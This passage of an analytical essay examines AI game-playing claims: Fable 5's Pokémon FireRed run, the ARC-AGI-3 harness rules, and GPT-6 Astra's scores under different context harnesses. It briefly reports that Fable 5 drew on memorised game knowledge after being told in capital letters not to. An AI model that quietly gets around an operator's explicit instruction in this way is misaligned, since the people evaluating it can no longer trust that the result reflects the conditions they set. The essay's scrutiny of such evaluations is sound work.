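| Notes | Not stated | Not stated | A text the model rewrites and sees every turn |
| Advice in the prompt | Not stated | Not stated | About 350 words on method, with no route or battle tips |
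| Restarts and attempts | Not stated | Not stated | One run without restarts |
| Distance played | Whole game | Whole game | 2,000 turns, one badge of eight |

Both full runs must have included some way to press buttons, and almost certainly some memory, because a whole playthrough is too long for one context. Hu infers from Anthropic's public code and writing that its harness used summaries and notes. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't establish whether the notes had ready-made headings. The missing information about restarts matters more, because finishing on the first attempt would be much stronger evidence than finishing once in twenty attempts, or after someone had reloaded the game whenever the model got stuck.

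### The replication

Fable 5 played a Chinese fan translation of FireRed in Hu's harness and won its first badge at turn 1,785, after $65.40 in model fees. Each turn is one screenshot and one decision. The result independently supports the first part of Anthropic's claim, but it comes from a single run, which stopped before the caves and boulder puzzles that had delayed earlier models for weeks.

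Hu says that the replication took the harsher option wherever Anthropic's description left something unspecified. Two details make it look slightly less harsh. Hu describes the notes as a blank page without categories, but the prompt included a suggestion to record the location, objective, team and key learnings. Hu also says that the game kept running while the model thought. But according to the prompt, the game advances only when Fable 5 acts, and the in-game clock moved by about 19 minutes in a session of almost seven hours. This suggests that the game was effectively paused for most of that time. The pausing probably made little difference in a turn-based game, but it would make a comparison with PokéAgent's continuously running game unfair.

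Before building the harness, Hu examined nine well-known public harnesses for playing Pokémon. Some put coordinates and a map number from the game's memory into every prompt, even though their makers claimed that the model saw only the screen. In one of them, the screenshot never reached the model. Only one of the nine supplied nothing but screenshots, and it had no memory mechanism and stopped after 100 turns. A vision-only claim is therefore worth checking against the harness's code, but this is not possible for the two completed FireRed runs.

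### What Fable 5 knew in advance

While preparing the logs for publication, Hu noticed that Fable 5 was writing about events before they happened. At turn 78 it wrote in its notes that the rival would choose Charmander and start a battle, and that the next errand was to collect Oak's Parcel from a shop in Viridian City. The parcel first came up in the game at turn 219. Later, while reasoning about an opponent on Route 3, the model tried to recall which creatures he used.

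The parcel is the best evidence because the name could not have come from the screen, and this evidence does not depend on the model's account of its own reasoning. The opponent is weaker evidence because his opening line may have prompted the memory.

Hu's prompt instructed the model in capital letters not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon, much as Zhang had told Gemini in 2025 to play as a newcomer. Fable 5 more or less complied by waiting for the screen to confirm its predictions. But its memorised knowledge still guided what it looked for, which is a large advantage in a game where players spend much of their time working out where to go next.

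Hu then ran Fable 5 on three more games with much the same harness.

| Game | Turns | Furthest point | Prior knowledge in the notes and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireRed | 2,000 | Route 3, after the first badge at turn 1,785 | Errands, names and the rival's choice |
| Crystal | 763, including restarts | Never got past an early route | The next towns and errands, in outline |
| Sapphire | 2,000 | The second gym leader, after the first badge at about turn 1,110 | The route and story events well ahead |
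| Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game from January 2026 | 2,000 | Middle of the first mission | General rules, and one location from FireRed |

Hu attributes the model's fluency to how well it remembers the game. The Sapphire run fits this explanation fairly well. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports that the model predicted a fight in the woods before entering them and wrote down a chain of later errands before the first gym battle. The model also called the game "Ruby", its sister edition, throughout. But Hu changed the harness as well as the game for this run, removing the list of things to note and the advice to press only a few buttons at a time. Hu credits those two changes for most of the extra speed.

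Fable 5's difficulty with Pokémon Crystal is harder to explain. The internet has plenty of guides to that game too, and the model correctly identified which town came next and determined that it could jump down ledges but not climb them. However, it could not find the way through on the screen, which looks at least as much like a failure of vision or navigation as a gap in memory.

The fan-made game comes closest to a test without a walkthrough. In *The Brave Wanderer* (2026), Hu estimates that Fable 5 got as far in this game as a human would in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in FireRed. It also produced 80% more output than in FireRed and described itself as "blocked" 905 times, compared with 264. It walked past a building where it could have healed its team, and when a quest sent it to that building hours later, it could not work out where to go. But it learned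 which kinds of water it could cross, and after losing to a fellow recruit, it trained its team and won the rematch.

Hu concludes that Fable 5 owed half of its fluency in FireRed to memorised guides. One run of each game is too little evidence for that figure, especially since, as Hu acknowledges, the fan-made game opens with a much harder maze. Fable 5 could also still use some of what it knew about FireRed, because the fan-made game reuses the menus, the battle system and one building, and the model remembered that the original building had doors with passwords. The comparison mostly removes knowledge of the plot and the routes, and it suggests that this knowledge helped a lot.

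### Training on games

Training could have prepared a model through practice as well as through reading about Pokémon. A developer could let a model play many games from screenshots and adjust its weights when it does well, which would improve the skills that the 2025 models lacked. Karten (2026), the PokéAgent paper's lead author, wrote after the Fable 5 announcement that his group had already trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to play games from vision alone. This shows that the method is feasible, but it is not evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI used it.

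Hu suspects that Anthropic may have given Fable 5 extra Pokémon material, and suggests quizzing models from several companies on obscure details of FireRed. If they all did well, ordinary internet text would be the likelier source of Fable 5's knowledge. The quiz could detect unusual factual knowledge, but practising on thousands of other games might not improve a model's score.

Models from more than one company now show skill at these games. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), published in October, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue, taking about 4, 7 and 12 times as many game frames as the human record. These results make it less likely that the skill comes from something only Anthropic knows, but several companies could still be training their models on games.

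### The zero-shot claim that survives

Hu's run was zero-shot in the 2020 sense, because the published prompt contains no worked examples. The two completed runs may have been too, but their prompts are not public. If the companies' descriptions are accurate, the completed runs show that current models can finish FireRed without maps, route planners or data from the game's memory. In that case, their success can't be explained by a harness that handled much of the perception and navigation, an explanation that fits much of the 2025 streams.

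The runs do not support the wider claim that nothing had prepared the model for the game. FireRed is a particularly poor test of that claim because people have been writing guides to its region since the 1990s.

Memory also can't explain the whole result. Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had learned the opening of Pokémon Red in training and had more help from their harnesses, but still got lost in the first bedroom. Fable 5 may well have learned more about the game than they did, but it must also be much better at reading the screen or acting on what it learned.

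Hu's proposed next experiment would separate these abilities better than a new game can. It keeps FireRed's graphics and rules but rearranges the map without telling the model, so memorised routes lead to the wrong places. A model that relies mostly on the screen should lose little time, while one that relies mostly on memory should keep walking towards the towns' old locations.

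## The ARC-AGI-3 rule against task-specific harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, set up its own studio to make games that no model could have read about. It released them in March 2026 as the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and keeps most of them private. It excludes harnesses made for the benchmark from its official leaderboard, partly because of an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around three of the games and the foundation tested them on the rest.

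### The games

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys. A player needs only basic ideas, for example that objects persist and that unsupported things fall.

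ARC Prize released three of the games early and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). In ls20, the player carries a symbol around a map and transforms it until it matches a target. In ft09, the player reproduces a pattern, and in vc33 the player shifts volume between objects until they reach set heights.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two finished every level on their first encounter with it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean a typical person can finish all of them. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

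The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing companies' models over the internet, and 55 fully private ones for a prize competition. *ARC-AGI-3* says the private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. But ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so the difference in difficulty is uncertain.

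### The score

The score depends on how many moves the agent makes in the game. Reasoning and tool calls are free. For one level, as Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, write it, the score is

S = min( (h/a)², 1.15 )

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline, the upper median among the people who finished the level. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, the score is (10/20)², or 25%. A model that takes 100 actions scores 1%, and one that takes 9 reaches the maximum of 115%. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115%.)

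Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. If a model finishes only the first three levels and takes twice the human number of actions on each, it scores 25% on each of those levels and 25% × 6/15 = 10% for the game. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so even perfect play on those three levels earns at most 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

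ARC Prize wanted to penalise blind searching. The winner of its 2025 preview competition, a small neural network that learned which actions change the screen, made about 256,000 moves to finish 18 levels. ARC Prize squares the score because a linear score would give half marks for taking twice as many actions as a human, which would not separate good play from mediocre play enough. momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that squaring punishes performance below the human level for no good reason and makes the score informative mainly near that level.

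The squaring also means that a large gain from a harness may only reflect fewer moves on levels the model could already solve. If a harness helps a model finish the level above in 20 moves instead of 40, the score rises from 6.25% to 25%.

To save money, ARC Prize stops an official run when the agent has used five times the human baseline on a level. An agent that finished the level at that point would score only 4% on it, so the foundation considers the effect negligible. The effect on that level's score is small, but the agent loses the chance to play the later levels, which carry more weight.

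### Two kinds of overfitting

ARC Prize wants official scores to exclude two kinds of preparation. **Task-specific overfitting** means using knowledge of the public games to train an agent or build a harness, then testing it on the same games. To illustrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that replays human moves and, by its account, scores 100% on the public set. **Domain-specific overfitting** means preparing an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on synthetic imitations or by putting strategies for this type of game in the prompt.

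Testing on hidden games mainly detects task-specific scaffolding. A memorised route through the game ls20 is useless in a hidden game, but advice that the first level usually teaches the controls would still help. ARC Prize wants to treat a model like a person who arrives at its testing centre without having heard of the benchmark, which amounts to Chollet's developer-aware standard.

For this reason, the official leaderboard gives every model the same short system prompt and no tools. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this testing without a harness, but the set-up still determined what a model could remember. The launch prompt included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." Fox and colleagues report that the benchmark's reference agents had a window of ten messages, which showed them only the last three to five boards. A model that discovered a rule on the first level therefore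 had to keep restating it in its replies to have it available much later.

This harness is minimal, and its memory rule later proved important. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scores 62.7% with notes it chooses to carry forward and 99.9% with retained reasoning and compaction. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score on the semi-private set was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

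ARC Prize publishes results from harnesses on a separate community leaderboard. Builders report their own scores, nearly always on the public games, and ARC Prize warns against treating these scores as evidence of progress towards general intelligence. It can choose an exceptional open-source entry for testing on the semi-private games. For ARC-AGI-3, the testing policy requires the semi-private score to be within 15 points of the public one.

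By the end of July 2026, three entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had scored between 99% and 100% on the public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) interprets its near-perfect results as saturation of the public set only. The games had been public since March, and the models in that study were released later, so their training data may have included material about the games.

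### The Duke harness on games its builders had not seen

Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses, giving them access only to the preview games ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then ran the harnesses on the full public set. The Duke University team that later wrote *PRO-LONG* built one of them. Each board has 4,096 cells, so a history of boards soon fills a model's context. The Duke harness kept the history outside the context and let the model search it by running Python code. With this harness, the model finished all three preview games in about as many actions as people needed.

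*ARC-AGI-3* gives two examples from the wider test, both with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Game | No crafted harness | Duke harness |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of TR87 | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The foundation concludes that the models can perceive the boards and use the interface well enough, because they succeed with the right harness. The TR87 result is good evidence for this, at least for similar games. The foundation also concludes that a harness's performance on games its builders have seen "does not translate to unseen environments", but its examples are much weaker evidence for that.

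Both examples come from the 22 games the researchers had not seen, and they show uneven transfer, with a score of 97.1% on TR87 and no improvement on the other game. Measuring how much the harness depended on the three preview games would require comparing its average gain on those three with its average gain on the other 22.

It is also unclear why the harness failed on BP35. It may have lacked something the game requires, or Opus 4.6 may have been too weak to use what it was given. Later results suggest the model was at least part of the problem. Fox and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 in their updated harness and averaged 97.4% over the 25 public games, taking the better of up to two runs on each. Even if Fable 5 scored 100% on every other game, it must have scored at least about 34% on BP35 to reach that average. But Fable 5 came out after the games became public, and it had up to 2,000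 actions per game.

Luck could also explain part of the contrast. In the team's later experiments, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over five runs, but it scored 60.1% when counting only its best run on each game. A score from one attempt at one game is therefore weak evidence about a harness.

Another agent gives some further evidence of transfer. Sergey Rodionov developed most of its first version on ls20 alone, as he explains in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026). Fox and colleagues report that a released version running GPT-5.5 scored 45.1% on the whole public set. Rodionov says that only the private games can directly test how well his approach generalises.

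In June, The Duck won the first milestone prize in ARC Prize's competition for its result on hidden games (ARC Prize, 2026). In The Duck, a small open model writes and runs Python code while it plays, which ARC Prize describes as similar to the Duke harness. The approach can evidently beat other entries on unseen games, but the win doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the harness.

### Which parts of the Duke harness are general

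Fox and colleagues published their prompts, so we can separate the general parts of the later harness from the specific ones. The prompt for ARC-AGI-3 is about 30 lines long. It tells the model that it is playing a grid-based puzzle game, that a rising score means a cleared level and that most games have a step limit or timer. It also suggests looking for connected shapes and considering whether each is a player, a wall, a goal or part of the display. These hints contain no solutions, but they are domain-specific, and a person walking into the testing centre would not get them.

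After every move, the harness adds the action, the resulting board and the model's plan to a text log, which the model can search with code. The team compared this harness with an ordinary coding agent that had nearly the same hints and the same tools and could write its own notes, but didn't have the log. Adding the log raised the score by an average of 18 points across three models. The hints can't explain this difference because both agents had them.

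The team also removed tools one at a time. With the full log, GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% when it could also search for text, 38.3% when Python was added, and 41.2% when it could also write and edit files. Most of the benefit came from analysing the history with code, an ability that would be useful for many other tasks.

The best evidence that the log is general comes from NetHack, a long dungeon game with very different rules. The team gave both agents a new prompt full of NetHack advice. Each agent played the same dungeon five times, but only one agent had the complete log from its earlier attempts. The log raised the average best progress score from 13.5% to 24.5% with GPT-5.6, and from 5.1% to 11.3% with Kimi K3, an open model.

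*ARC-AGI-3* says that gains from specially engineered harnesses transfer even less to new domains than to new games. That claim is too strong for the log, although it may be true of the hints. But NetHack is still a game played in text, so this is not evidence about other domains, such as office work.

A harness that helps on every ARC-AGI-3 game, including the hidden ones, may still be the kind of domain-specific overfitting the foundation wants to exclude. The foundation's case for excluding such a harness is based on what the score is supposed to measure, so the rule does not depend on the claim that harnesses fail to transfer.

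### Arcgentica

On launch day, the company Symbolica announced a much higher score than any on the official leaderboard. In its harness, Arcgentica, a main instance of Claude Opus 4.6, called the orchestrator, never plays the game directly but gives jobs to four kinds of sub-agent, called Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver. For example, an Explorer might try the controls while a Theorist proposes rules to explain what happened.

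The sub-agents return short text summaries, so the orchestrator can follow the overall plan without filling its context with boards. They also record hypotheses and findings in a shared memory. The sub-agents resemble the pathfinder and boulder strategist in Gemini's Pokémon harness, but their roles are broader, because exploring, theorising and testing are useful in most unfamiliar situations. Still, an engineer chose this division of labour for a benchmark about exploring and working out rules.

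Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 36.08% on the public games, with 113 of 182 levels and 7 of 25 games completed, for $1,005. The score is self-reported. Symbolica compares it with 0.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.3% for GPT-5.4 without the harness.

In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News discussion, the commenter lairv wrote that the developers had said the harness was not specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the published prompts. Another commenter said the prompts encoded a great deal of knowledge about the tasks. A former developer of Agentica, the software kit that Arcgentica is built on, answered that the kit is general and only the interface to the games is specific. According to this developer, the prompts explain how best to use the tools but give the model no solutions.

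These positions are largely compatible. In ARC Prize's terms, a prompt that gives advice on this type of game but no solutions is domain-specific overfitting, though not necessarily task-specific.

Symbolica's results for individual games fit this description. The company had early access to the three preview games, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Arcgentica solved all of them before launch. In the launch run it scored 77.6% on ft09, 17.1% on vc33 and 7.1% on ls20. That is an average of 34%, compared with 36% on the other 22 games. The harness did no better on the games its builders had known longest, although three games are a small sample and Symbolica may have adjusted the harness on other games before publishing. Like the Duke harness, it did well on TR87 (69.2%) and failed almost completely on BP35 (0.2%).

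### Comparing 36% with less than 1%

Several people in the Hacker News thread objected that Symbolica had used the public games, which ARC Prize intended for demonstration. Symbolica's chart caption labels all the scores as public-set results, but the low baselines appear to be ARC Prize's launch results on the semi-private set. If so, the scores being compared come from different games as well as different harnesses.

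In March, the foundation's statement that the public games were easier suggested that Arcgentica had an advantage. The newer testing policy implies the reverse. Either way, the two scores are not comparable, because the builders could inspect the public games but only ARC Prize could inspect the semi-private ones.

Fox and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, using the same model on the same 25 games. They recalculated Arcgentica's score with the current scoring program, which raised it to 39.0%. They also report that the log added 15.7 to 21.0 points for each model they tested, which implies the range shown below for the plain coding agent.

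| Harness around Opus 4.6 | What it supplies | Score on the public games |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent without a log | Current board, files, Python and general hints | About 21–27% |
| Arcgentica | Orchestrator, four kinds of sub-agent and shared memory | 39.0% |
| PRO-LONG | The coding agent's tools and hints, plus a complete log | 42.4% |

An ordinary coding agent with some hints therefore reaches more than half of Arcgentica's score. The specialised sub-agents may account for some of the rest, but they did no better than a searchable text file. The 3-point gap between Arcgentica and PRO-LONG is too small to rank them, because scores vary so much between runs and Symbolica released only one run per game.

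### Who should build the tools

Some critics think the official rule excludes a legitimate way of solving problems, since people use tools too. A commenter in the thread called the restriction arbitrary because any use of tools requires a harness. momom2 compares the rule to refusing chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

ARC Prize accepts that harnesses are economically valuable, which is why it created the community leaderboard. But it argues that a generally intelligent system should not need outside help designed for each new task. Such a system should recognise for itself that a game needs an Explorer and a Theorist, and build them.

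This is a good argument against supplying hints, puzzle solvers or ready-made specialists, but a less convincing one against supplying Python, since a model can't build a working tool without somewhere to run it. When ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, the harness provided a place to run code, and the model wrote its own board parsers and planners.

The foundation withholds code execution for a separate reason. Its human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and it wants people and models to take the test under the same conditions. This makes the comparison with humans cleaner, but the official score therefore measures what a model can do without a tool that most deployed coding agents have.

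General tools also don't guarantee a high score. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an agent harness not made for this benchmark, and allowed it to use memory and run code. It scored 5.2% on the public games. The leaderboard doesn't list the model used, so we can't tell how much of the gap between this score and the Duke result comes from the harness.

ARC Prize also expects the disagreement to matter less over time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that companies will build the best harness ideas into the models they sell, if the ideas are general enough. Its example is chain of thought, which by its account began as an outside harness around GPT-3. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and in 2024 released o1, a model that had learned to produce intermediate steps without being asked.

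The prediction is awkward for the rule because it makes the distinction depend on who runs a tool as well as on how general the tool is. If an outside engineer gives a model a searchable history, the result belongs on the community leaderboard, but if the model's developer builds the same feature into its own service, the result can count as the model's score. ARC Prize can't see what happens behind the developer's interface.

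As a partial safeguard against this, ARC Prize requires commercial services to earn more than $10 million a month to qualify for its official leaderboard. It reasons that a company with that many paying customers is under pressure to make its product generally useful. Those customers would get little value from a feature that helps only with ARC-AGI-3. But a large company could still train its model on imitations of the benchmark's games, and the revenue requirement would not reveal it. ARC Prize suspects this kind of training happened with its two earlier benchmarks.

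## ARC-AGI-3 scores when the model keeps its reasoning

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found the low score puzzling because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI examined some of the model's attempts and blamed much of its confusion on the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually dropped the moves as well. OpenAI replaced both behaviours with two general settings of its own service. With these settings, which contain nothing about the games, the score on the public games nearly tripled.

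### What the official harness discarded

Models like GPT-5.6 Sol write private reasoning before they reply. In ARC-AGI-3 the reply is usually short because the harness accepts only one action at a time, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*. So a game of 200 moves takes at least 200 calls to the model.

After each move, the official harness sends back the boards, the moves and the model's notes, but not its reasoning. In a hypothetical game, stepping on a blue square rotates the symbol the player is carrying. On move 30, after a lot of reasoning, the model works out this rule, sees that the symbol needs two more rotations and plans a route around a wall to the blue square. It replies with "up" and a brief note. On move 31, the model can see that it went up, but unless the note explained why, it has to work out the rule and the route again before choosing its next move. The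 same thing happens on move 32.

The harness also used rolling truncation, which dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 boards. This limit still left more room than the ten messages that Fox and colleagues reported for the benchmark's reference agents. By move 80 in the invented game, the boards that first showed the symbol rotating would be gone. The model would then have lost both its conclusion and the evidence for it, and more thinking could not recover the evidence. OpenAI adds that models perform slightly worse when their context is nearly full, which happens for much of a game under rolling truncation.

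With retained reasoning, the harness sends the previous response's identifier with each new board, and OpenAI's service restores the private reasoning behind that response. On move 31, the model already has its plan and only needs to check that the last move worked. When the context gets too long, compaction replaces it with a summary, which can carry the rule about the blue square into later levels even though the early boards are gone.

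### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning level on the public games. The model scored 13.3% in the official harness. With both settings turned on, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The drop in output tokens is good evidence for OpenAI's explanation, because a model that no longer has to reinterpret the game on every turn should write less before each move. The tripling of the score is harder to interpret. With the squared formula, using about 40% fewer moves on the same levels would also have nearly tripled it. But GPT-5.6 Sol clearly solved new levels too. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

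OpenAI's headline result combines the two settings, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also tested its own model, and used games that anyone can study. For the next OpenAI model, ARC Prize ran the test and used the semi-private games instead.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra under two conditions. The **Standard harness** gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The **Provider Adapter harness** uses the model developer's own features for managing context. For Astra, these are compaction and retained reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read.

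ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies. The table lists each run's score on the semi-private games and its cost.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 points |
| Xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 points |
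| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 points |

Each score comes from a single run because ARC Prize does not average scores. With 55 semi-private games, each game is worth about 1.8 points, so the differences within the Provider Adapter column are less than two games and don't show which effort level is best. The gaps between the columns are far too large and consistent to be luck. The usual headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best run from each column, so it compares different effort levels.

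Raising the reasoning effort from low to max increased the score from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. This fits OpenAI's account, because a model that has to rebuild its understanding on every move benefits more from extra reasoning each time.

The 61.5-point gap in the bottom row is harder to explain. If "none" really turns private reasoning off, Astra had no private reasoning to keep, so the gap must come from compaction or some other difference in how the two harnesses handle the history. Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. Without private reasoning, it may have done its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness could carry forward, while at low effort it did some of that thinking in private and lost it. This is only a guess, since there was one run per setting.

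The Provider Adapter was cheaper than the Standard harness at every effort level. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. This figure includes all tokens, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's, which counts only output tokens. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy. The limit could affect comparisons with other models if ARC Prize enforced it for them, because the Standard harness uses up a budget faster and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts any task without a full output as wrong.

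With the adapter and max effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than models, even after models learned to finish the games.

Astra's 62.7% is also far above any earlier official score, and it depended partly on good note-taking. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a shorthand for its notes. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meaning changes to the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10. The Standard harness therefore tests whether a model can identify and record what it will need later, as well as whether it can work out the game.

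### The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and notes that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

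| Model and games | Without the provider's context features | With them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private | 7.8% | Missing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public (OpenAI's test) | 13.3% | 38.3% |

The misleading comparison puts Astra with the Provider Adapter 92.1 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in the Standard harness. Of those points, 54.9 are Astra's lead when both models use the Standard harness, and 37.2 are Astra's gain from switching to the Provider Adapter. We can separate the two because ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses. Nobody had done the same for Claude and Gemini when people compared their Pokémon streams in April 2025. Astra's lead when both models use the Provider Adapter is still unknown because GPT-5.6 Sol's score with it is missing.

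OpenAI's 38.3% can't substitute for a leaderboard score because it comes from different games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored on the official leaderboard, but the two scores differ in both harness and games. We can't adjust for the difference in difficulty because ARC Prize's March paper and its later policy contradict each other on which set of games is harder. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. This suggests that the public games were easier for that model, but two scores are not enough to settle which set is harder.

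TNW also reports that OpenAI's figure for Astra changed from 98.6% in the draft journalists received before the launch to 99.99% in the live post. The earlier figure matches the run at max effort. Reporting the best of six runs exaggerates the result only slightly here, because all six are close to 100%, but it could matter more for a model whose scores vary more.

### The Strands Agents claim

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the makers of Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level in their harness. They compare the 99.95% with Opus 5's official score of 30.16% and say the difference shows how much intelligence goes unused without a harness.

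| | Official result | Strands Agents' result |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.16% | 99.95% |
| Who ran it | ARC Prize | The vendor |
| Games | Semi-private | 25 games, the size of the public set |
| Tools | None | Shell, text search, files and Python |
| Record of the game | What the official harness carries forward | Current board and a log of earlier ones, in files |
| Prompt | Same short prompt for every model | Text not given in the post |
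| Attempts | One run | Not stated |

The 25 games are almost certainly the public ones, because ARC Prize runs the semi-private games itself. The two scores therefore come from different games, tools and memory setups, and possibly different prompts and numbers of attempts, so the difference of almost 70 points does not measure what the Strands harness adds to Opus 5. The Strands score is plausible, since other harnesses have come close to 100% on the public games.

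Strands Agents calls this the same minimal harness that developers use in production, which fairly describes the agent loop and the basic tools. But the code excerpt in the post also draws on Fox and colleagues' PRO-LONG harness and includes a runner that writes the boards to files and checks planned moves. If Strands Agents reused the hints in PRO-LONG's prompt, Opus 5 had some advice about this type of game that a production user would not supply.

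The number of attempts matters because a model can learn from earlier ones. Agno, another maker of agent software, reports that a small model's score rose from 37.33% to 96.42% after it received what a stronger model had learned. Such a result may be useful to a company that repeats similar jobs, but it is not comparable with a score from a first attempt. Nothing in the Strands post suggests that Opus 5 had such help. A statement that it played each game once, starting from an empty log, would rule this out.

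The code also shows that a model can compensate for forgetting without keeping its reasoning. Each time the runner needs more moves, it starts a new agent, which can search the log and reuse scripts that earlier agents wrote. Opus 5 could also queue several moves at once, so it did not have to reconsider its plan after each one.

### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize's main argument for the Standard harness is that it makes models comparable. If every model receives the same information through the same interface, a higher score can't be due to one company's better system for managing context. The foundation also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness, because it supplies everything such a system needs and lets the system decide what to write down.

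An identical interface can still favour some models over others. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol to work with its earlier reasoning available and runs it that way in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. Removing that reasoning puts the model in a situation it was not trained for, and a model trained differently might lose less. The Decoder also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize's July harness used an older type of interface for OpenAI's model that lacked features Claude's interface already offered.

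The comparison with people doesn't clearly favour the Standard harness either. ARC Prize wants people and models to take the test under the same conditions. But its human testers could remember what they had just been thinking, while a model whose private reasoning disappears after each move keeps only the thinking it wrote in its notes.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings that companies deploy, because these best match what people use. Someone choosing a model for long tasks will usually have retained reasoning and compaction available, so a score without them underestimates the performance that person can expect. However, each company has its own context features, which makes scores harder to compare across companies. If Gemini beats Claude when each uses its own developer's adapter, the cause may be a better model or a better summariser.

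Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's position in July. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to all users of a company's interface. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" between companies but considered it acceptable if they report their settings and costs clearly.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both can be right, because any customer can turn the features on for Astra, but Google can't use OpenAI's service to manage Gemini's context.

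The Provider Adapter score is more useful to a buyer. A researcher who wants to know how much better Astra is than GPT-5.6 Sol can use any harness in which both models have run, which so far is only the Standard harness. ARC Prize now promises to publish both scores, which serves both readers and requires little beyond the extra runs.

### Whether the gap reflects knowledge of the games

Astra's gain from the Provider Adapter is very unlikely to come from an engineer's knowledge of ARC-AGI-3. Retained reasoning and compaction would work unchanged in a spreadsheet task, and OpenAI was already using both in its products. Both features also raised the score on semi-private games, which OpenAI's engineers were not supposed to have seen. ARC Prize requires companies not to keep data from its tests, though it admits that some data may leak over time.

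A small doubt remains because ARC Prize can't see inside the service. A company could in principle instruct its summariser to keep the kinds of facts that matter in puzzle games, though there is no sign that OpenAI did.

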